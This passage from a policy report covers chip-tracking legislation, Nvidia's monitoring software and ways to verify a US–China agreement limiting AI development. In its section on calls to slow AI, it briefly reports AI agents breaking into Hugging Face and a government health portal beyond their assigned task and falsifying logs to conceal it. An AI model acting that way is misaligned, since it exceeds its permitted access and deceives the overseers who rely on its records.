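| On-site audit | Low per chip at large sites, high at small ones | Any chip, including offline ones | Good on the day if unannounced |
| Company attestation | Low | Chips the company itself controls | Depends on the company's honesty |
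| Registry | Moderate, since someone must record every move | Any chip with a serial number | Depends on honest reports, but helps trace chips found later |

These cost rankings are rough, and the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department estimate the actual costs. The methods work best together. A registry could list every chip and signal checks could cover the connected ones, so inspectors could focus on sites where chips had stopped responding.

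### Paying informants

People inside a smuggling operation know things that neither a signal nor an audit can reveal, such as who really owns a shell company. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay them to come forward. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), an informant whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would run a secure website for reports, open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, and update the informant every 30 days. Informants would also be promised confidentiality and protection from retaliation.

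The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions an American company that paid $140 million in fines after its software ended up in Chinese missile simulations. A reward in such a case would be between $14 million and $42 million, enough to tempt a warehouse manager or an accountant to report a violation. Fines would pay for the programme, so it would need no new money from Congress. But it would need staff, and the bureau, already slow to process licences, could struggle to investigate every credible report within two months. When the Senate passed the bill, it still had to pass the House.

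### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most detailed recent version of the Chip Security Act is an amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in late June 2026 (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three chip bills. The final text was still unpublished, so some details may differ.

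**Chips covered.** The requirement applies to export-controlled advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, when a company exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards are therefore exempt, although C4ADS found that smugglers had moved Nvidia AD102 chips, which Nvidia uses in both gaming and data-centre cards, through Southeast Asia. Chips inside the United States are also exempt, so a smuggler might get untracked chips by buying servers for an American address and secretly shipping them abroad.

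**Mechanisms.** Each exported chip must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to China or another country of concern. The text offers a choice:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable
- location verification by signal delay, using software or firmware
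- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

A company that attests must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit Microsoft or Google in Johor, but not a server maker such as Supermicro, which loses control of its machines when it sells them.

Dorsey writes that companies could choose the method that suits them. The June text gives more of that power to Commerce, which may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could let an American cloud company attest to its chips in Germany while requiring signal checks from a small operator in Malaysia.

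**Deadlines.** Commerce would have to start work on the day the act became law.

| Step | Time allowed | If the act becomes law in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of improvements | 2 years | December 2028 |
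| Last date to require improvements from that study | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

These are upper limits, and Commerce could move faster. If it took all the time allowed, the first mechanisms would arrive just before 2028. The improvements might then come too late to matter to people who think that year is decisive.

**Reports of missing chips.** The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which is necessary at scale. Without that time, if a million exported chips were monitored and 5% broke down in a year, BIS would receive about 137 false alarms a day.

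Commerce would repeat the study of improvements annually for three years after the first. It would look at ways to prevent tampering, what they cost, whether they slow the chips or create new security flaws, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them on a large scale. It would also recommend where export rules could be looser for chips with good mechanisms.

Commerce may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and may demand this information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify compliance with an AI treaty. Commerce may also waive any of the requirements if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and harm national security, and that its other powers can't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to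 give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The act says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is narrower than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's claim that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. The act could not be the basis for an order requiring such a mechanism, but it also says that it doesn't limit Commerce's other enforcement powers, and it doesn't stop a company from adding a kill switch voluntarily.

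### How the bill changed after 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version in May 2025. The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was shorter and tougher.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | One of several mechanisms, including audits and attestations |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year |
| Reports of diversion | Required when a company has credible information | Optional for Commerce to require, but triggered when a check fails |
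| Further study | Includes checks on what chips are computing, and ways to alter smuggled chips | Concentrates on tampering and detection |
| Adding mechanisms after the study | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce not directed to require them |
| Waiver | None | Available, with notice to Congress |

By July 2025, a redraft of the bill in the records of the US House of Representatives listed audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms. Another redraft in August moved the deadline to one year but still called for location verification (US House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version, which Rehman quotes, made it compulsory to report failed checks, but by June reporting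 them had become optional.

Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the longer deadlines, and it probably does, but some of the changes also made the bill more workable. A bill that allowed only location verification couldn't have been applied to air-gapped data centres, which can't answer a signal. The new trigger for reports is also better. Under the 2025 draft, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved, which gave it a reason not to look. Under the 2026 text, a chip's failure to respond could be enough to trigger a report. Making that report optional weakens the bill more than any other change, because a failed check is of little use unless BIS hears about it.

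Senator Elizabeth Warren, describing a bill she supports, said before the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill doesn't require every exported chip to be tagged, because a data centre could comply through audits alone.

### Whether tracking would work

When the Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, John Moolenaar of the House committee on China said it would protect American industry and jobs and limit adversaries' access to compute. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill followed his committee's report on DeepSeek, which concluded that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips. Supporters also point to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called on the government to explore location verification.

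Supporters of tracking also make an economic argument. If BIS can't tell where chips go, it must either refuse sales to countries with a smuggling problem, which pushes them towards Chinese suppliers, or accept that some of the chips will reach China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports with tracking. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where most buyers now need a licence, but the bill only calls for Commerce to recommend looser rules.

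The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any mandate, and warned that tracked chips would be less attractive to foreign customers. Supporters answered that nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it, and that engineers had already built working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

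The prototypes show that a chip can answer a timed challenge. They are much weaker evidence that location checks would work for millions of chips in hundreds of data centres, where the hard part may be telling broken chips from stolen ones. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing, which develops location verification for AI chips, could help supply the technology, but they are not neutral judges of whether it works because they would gain customers from a mandate.

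Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, says Nvidia was more confident in private that chips could be tracked than its trade association was in public. He said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to questions about the account, but it is consistent with the company's earlier public statement, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that software for this was "technically feasible to develop".

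Feasibility could also limit what Commerce can order, because the June text allows only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. A company that wanted to avoid signal checks could argue that the checks were still experimental in December 2026 and that audits or attestations should be enough. That argument becomes weaker the more widely Nvidia deploys its own tracking software before then.

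### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly as a way for customers to manage large data centres. The customer installs a program on its servers that reads each chip's temperature, power use, configuration and location and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's tracking technology estimates location partly from network delays. The program only reads data and can't disable a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling because customers could decline to use it.

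Nvidia then tightened the terms as pressure grew in Washington. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify to the House in private, it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and that Nvidia will visit customers' sites after delivery.

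TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement and has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Much of the hardware smuggled in earlier years was Hopper or older.

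The software covers more than 100,000 chips, under 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse it, although it could stop supplying them. A smuggler could also buy through a company that isn't a neocloud. These gaps are the best argument for a law, which would also apply to AMD and other designers and would not depend on Nvidia's willingness to police its customers.

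Even a tracking law that worked perfectly would have a modest effect on the compute totals for 2028. In the worked projection, smuggling adds about 0.7 million H100-equivalents a year. If tracking began in December 2027 and stopped all smuggling, China would end 2028 with about 4% less compute under the looser policy. If smuggling were the only gap in otherwise strict controls, the reduction would be about 9%. Chips that reached China before tracking began would stay there.

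### The dispute over hidden access

Foreign buyers worry instead that a chip able to report its location to an American server might do other things for the American government. This concern led the Chinese internet regulator to ask Nvidia about back doors (ways into a system that its owner doesn't know about) in the H20. Nvidia says, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

Supporters of the bill say location checks are none of these things. The software would be public, the owner would install it, and the chip would sign a random number without revealing anything about its work. They contrast this with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave the authorities a built-in way to read private messages, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and contact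 the authorities only if something went wrong. But the June text also lets Commerce verify locations itself and keep its own list of users, so the government's role could become larger than supporters suggest.

Beijing's suspicion of American intentions had some basis, although nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a back door, and Beijing had other reasons to discourage companies from buying it. The 2025 draft ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would mean changing how a chip works after it has left American control. Foster also told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

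A foreign customer can't easily check that such a function is absent. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so anyone can read the program that runs on the server. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, is harder to check because outsiders generally can't inspect all of it and the manufacturer can change it through updates. This problem existed before anyone proposed tracking, but a tracking requirement makes it more visible and gives Chinese officials another argument for buying from Huawei.

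Customers in friendly countries may share some of the concern, because they lost access to Anthropic's best models for a time in June 2026. The bill requires Commerce to work out how tracking can operate in countries whose laws restrict the export of data, but it can't bind a later Congress. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. That would address the main weakness of location checks, which is that a smuggled chip can keep working unnoticed. It would also let Washington shut off a chip abroad by refusing to renew its licence.

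## Verifying limits on AI between rival states

The Chip Security Act would help the United States enforce its own rules against China. An American server would send a challenge to a chip designed by an American company, so Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the result. If both governments decided that some AI development was too dangerous, they might agree to limit it, and they would then need a different kind of check. Each would want proof that the other was complying, so both would have to trust the equipment, and each would have to let the other learn something about its data centres.

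### The calls to slow AI

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the break-in happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to conceal their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

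Some of the people who build AI also began to ask for a slowdown. Employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the co-founder's two reasons for pacing development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and at Hugging Face, agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra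 year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether it followed its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter chip controls.

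The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

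The Institute for Progress was more cautious about the employees' letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find real evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation, but are less sure how dangerous that would be or whether slowing it would do more good than harm. They still want the government to speed up work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one. They also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in such negotiations.

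So far the new checks in the United States are domestic. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Because American companies hire these auditors, the audits would not give Beijing proof that the United States was keeping to any limit on AI.

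### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round of talks was due by November. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

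Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that before an incident channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely example was an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the American level to believe it can catch up.

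Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

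VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, although it had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rule earlier that week (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

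### What an agreement could limit

A fuller agreement could limit how many chips a country has, how large its training runs are, or what it uses AI for. Verifying each of these limits requires different information.

| Limit | Example | What inspectors would need to know | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | No more than 10 million H100-equivalents per country | The number, type and location of all AI chips, old and new | Leave chips off the list |
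| Training runs | No run above 10²⁶ operations | What every large cluster computes, and for how long | Use a secret cluster |
| Use | No mass release of a model until it passes agreed safety tests | Which model each cluster runs, and its real test results | Submit a different model for testing |

A limit on training runs is only a rough substitute for a limit on danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a training limit because experts don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a limit directly in terms of safety. Governments already use such thresholds in their own laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on developers to report the figure.

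The most detailed plan for checking an agreement comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule: inspectors have to find out which models, data and code a country used, and then test them. They divide this into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the computation the country describes
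- confirm the test results for those models, and that the data and code follow the rules
- account for all the computing in known data centres
- make sure there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips

A country that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country would hide a data centre and face only a 20% risk of being caught.

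The RAND plan covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Monitoring compute would do little to verify the Shenzhen understanding, the one limit that Trump and Xi have agreed on, because a weapon may need few chips and a data centre's power use doesn't show whether an officer approved a strike.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI for now, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025, in the form of a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so inspectors would have to look for equipment that could be in almost any office building.

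### Counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps accounts of the material at each site. Inspectors could do the same for chips:

chips a country should have = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Inspectors would compare the result with what they found in data centres and warehouses, and investigate any difference. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips finer than 14 nanometres. Inspectors at those plants could register each chip by serial number and follow it until its owner scrapped it.

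Counting the AI chips a country already has is harder than tracking new ones, because countries have been buying chips for years without a common register. A mistake in the first count also carries over into every later year. If a country leaves 100,000 chips off its first declaration, its total will still be wrong by 100,000 even if every chip made afterwards is recorded correctly.

### What a hidden stock could do

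Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the figure the AI Diffusion Rule used for its control on model weights. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a real training run it might average 40% of that, so in 100 days one chip would perform:

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

About 29,000 H100 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. China would need to gather less than 5% of them in one place to break the limit in that time.

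The width of Epoch AI's range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, is a bigger problem than the median of 660,000. If China had 290,000 chips and declared them honestly, American officials who believed the median would suspect it of hiding 370,000. A declaration of 660,000 would look right to them even if China had 1.6 million, which would leave it enough undeclared chips for 32 secret clusters. Without purchase and shipping records, inspectors could not tell an honest declaration from a false one.

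Smuggled chips are awkward to use. Many arrive in small lots of different models. Running 29,000 H100s would take about 40 megawatts, including cooling and other overhead. That is a seventh of the power that the cooling at Huawei's Horinger data centre can handle, so satellites might find the site. However, an operator could place it among factories that use more power. Hidden chips also wear out and become outdated. A country would gain little from its best illegal chips if it had to keep them scattered in warehouses.

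Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If they halved the compute required every year, then after three years about 3,700 H100s could do in 100 days the training that once took 29,000. DeepSeek had already trained V3 with only a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement would need to lower its limit from time to time, and with each reduction a smaller hidden stock of chips would become dangerous.

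China would also have reason to worry. The United States has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, so even an American declaration that was 99.9% accurate could leave out 29,000 of them, enough for a banned run. The Chip Security Act would not help, because it exempts chips inside the United States.

### Watching declared data centres

Inspectors could start visiting data centres without any new technology. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of staff and doesn't show what happens between visits.

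Power meters can monitor a data center continuously. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, and a cluster of 29,000 H100s would use more than 250 times as much. Infrared cameras could also detect heat from an undeclared site. But inspectors can't tell an AI training run from a climate simulation by reading a power meter.

Software can identify AI training more accurately if it also has data on network traffic and on how busy each part of a chip is. In one set of tests, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise a training run. Even if nobody cheated, people would need to follow up on its results, because if it were wrong about 5% of ordinary workloads, it would raise about 50 false alarms for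 every 1,000.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors also use sensors to estimate how much computing a site has done, and subtract the work that its owner has declared:

unexplained operations = estimated operations − declared operations

This requires great precision. At 40% utilisation, 30 million H100-equivalents would perform about 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. An error of 1% would leave 10²⁷ operations unaccounted for, enough for ten banned runs. Random errors at different sites would partly cancel out, but a consistent error in the method would not. This is one reason to set the limit high. The RAND paper suggests it may be practical to monitor only work that uses hundreds of thousands of chips, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

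Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, could provide more detail, because training usually sends much more traffic between chips than serving users does. Technicians could add them to existing data centres. However, researchers still have to work out how to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

### Re-running samples of training

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should keep a record of the training they do. Ansari describes the method, which builds on earlier work on proving that a model came from a particular training run:

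1. At intervals, software built into the chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
2. It calculates a hash of the snapshot, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the snapshot later. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that inspectors trust.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their logs.
4. They take a saved snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check that they arrive at the following snapshot.

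Random sampling can let inspectors detect a secret training run by examining a small share of a country's declared chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors examine 100 declared chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is about 95% (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰). That chip's hashes would not match any declared training. But if the 29,000 chips were undeclared, inspectors would never pick one, because they sample only from declared chips.

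Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the training. If the record of a run contained 30,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 1% of the original computing and give inspectors a 95% chance of catching a company that had falsified one segment in a hundred. In practice the snapshots won't match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, and a cheat could try to hide false work within them. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the problems researchers still have to solve.

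Secrecy is a harder problem, because inspectors need the weights, data and code to repeat the training, and these are a laboratory's most valuable secrets and may be military secrets too. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim mathematically without revealing the data behind it, could avoid exposing them, but Shavit found that it would take far too much computing for large models. He suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral computing cluster that would run the checks and could report only whether a training run had passed.

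Each side would then have to trust the chips in that cluster. China would have reason to suspect Nvidia chips, and the United States would have reason to suspect Huawei chips. The inspectors could run each check on both and compare the results, although the rounding differences would probably be larger between two designs. RAND also lists a small cluster that both countries can guard and examine among the things still to be built.

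### Chips that report or limit their own work

Chips could also confirm what they run. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that can use secret keys, fixed in the chip at manufacture, to confirm which software started on it. This could let a company prove it had run an agreed safety test without showing its model to an inspector. But Ansari reports that the available versions did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

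A chip could also count its operations. The H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults, but an owner who controls the chip's firmware could tamper with them. A more tamper-resistant design by the researcher James Petrie would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each needing fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would allow a set amount of computing, then stop part of the chip unless it received a new licence. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a separate processor, which can inspect everything that goes in and out and erase its own secrets if someone opens the case.

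If one government issued the licences, it could switch off another country's data centres during a dispute. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each licence, or any order to disable chips. No prototype of such shared control exists, and designers would have to decide what happens when one government refuses to answer.

These chips would also arrive late. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed, and warns that there is limited time to introduce them because they depend on a few manufacturers dominating the market.

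Until then, an agreement would have to rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which governments could begin with little preparation. A secret project needs engineers, builders and researchers, and any of them might report it. Whether anyone would depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project would be taking a great personal risk.

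### Whether fear of AI leads to chip records

The case for keeping chip records now is that fear of AI will lead to limits on it, that those limits will have to be verified, and that verifying them will require records started years earlier. The evidence for each step is uneven.

Fear has not yet led the two countries to agree on limits to AI development. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and both governments see AI as a source of national power. Some American policymakers may also prefer a large lead to an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead, and Anthropic argues that such a lead would make AI safer.

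A disaster could make the two governments more willing to accept limits. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis helped lead the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate on nuclear weapons. By then both had seen what the weapons could do, whereas the worst AI disasters are still predictions. The break-ins of 2026 prompted talks about a hotline, but neither government responded by offering to limit its own AI development.

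The terms would also be hard to agree on. A freeze on chip stocks would lock in a six- or sevenfold American advantage over China, while equal stocks would require the United States to give up most of its chips. A common limit on the size of training runs looks fairer, but the United States could still try many more ideas below the limit. It would have enough chips for about a thousand runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, compared with about 150 for China.

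Countries don't always demand verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. The Shenzhen understanding has no means of verification. Governments can accept a lack of verification when they give up little or don't expect to rely on the agreement. They are much less likely to accept it for a limit on AI training, because a country that kept the limit while its rival broke it could fall behind in a technology that both consider decisive.

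Early records are needed because chips that changed hands secretly in 2025 will be hard to count in 2030. Records that the owner kept for other reasons can sometimes fill the gap. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons before it let in IAEA inspectors, who then used the daily logs of its enrichment plant to work out how much weapons material it had made. That took full cooperation from a government that wanted the world to believe it. Chip smugglers have good reason to destroy their records, and China has little reason to help reconstruct them while the United States treats the chips as contraband.

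In December 2026, Congress was considering chip tracking more because of rivalry with China than because of fear of AI. The sponsors talk about smuggling, and the blogger Rehman is unusual in supporting a chip register partly to help a future treaty. Fear of AI has so far led mostly to research on verification and proposals to fund more of it. Both motives can support the same measure, since a register built to catch smugglers would also give treaty inspectors a better initial count of chips.

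### Tracking by one side

American records would cover a shrinking part of China's compute. China's own designers had supplied about 900,000 H100-equivalents by April 2026, and Chinese factories could add 3 million more in 2027 and 2028. Huawei has no duty to report any of these chips to Washington. Verifying an agreement would require access to SMIC's production figures and Huawei's sales figures. China would surely ask for the same from Nvidia, and from TSMC for the chips it makes for American companies.

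Tracking that only Washington controls could also make such access harder to negotiate. China's internet regulator cited the American tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20. Chinese owners will want to hide smuggled chips as long as declaring them could get their suppliers prosecuted, so an agreement might need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Critics would call this a reward for smuggling, but it might be the only practical way to get these chips counted.

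Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers used exported chips, Washington could replace some bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses. In theory, this would give China better chips and American companies more sales. Neither government has proposed such a trade. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy under licence and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne.
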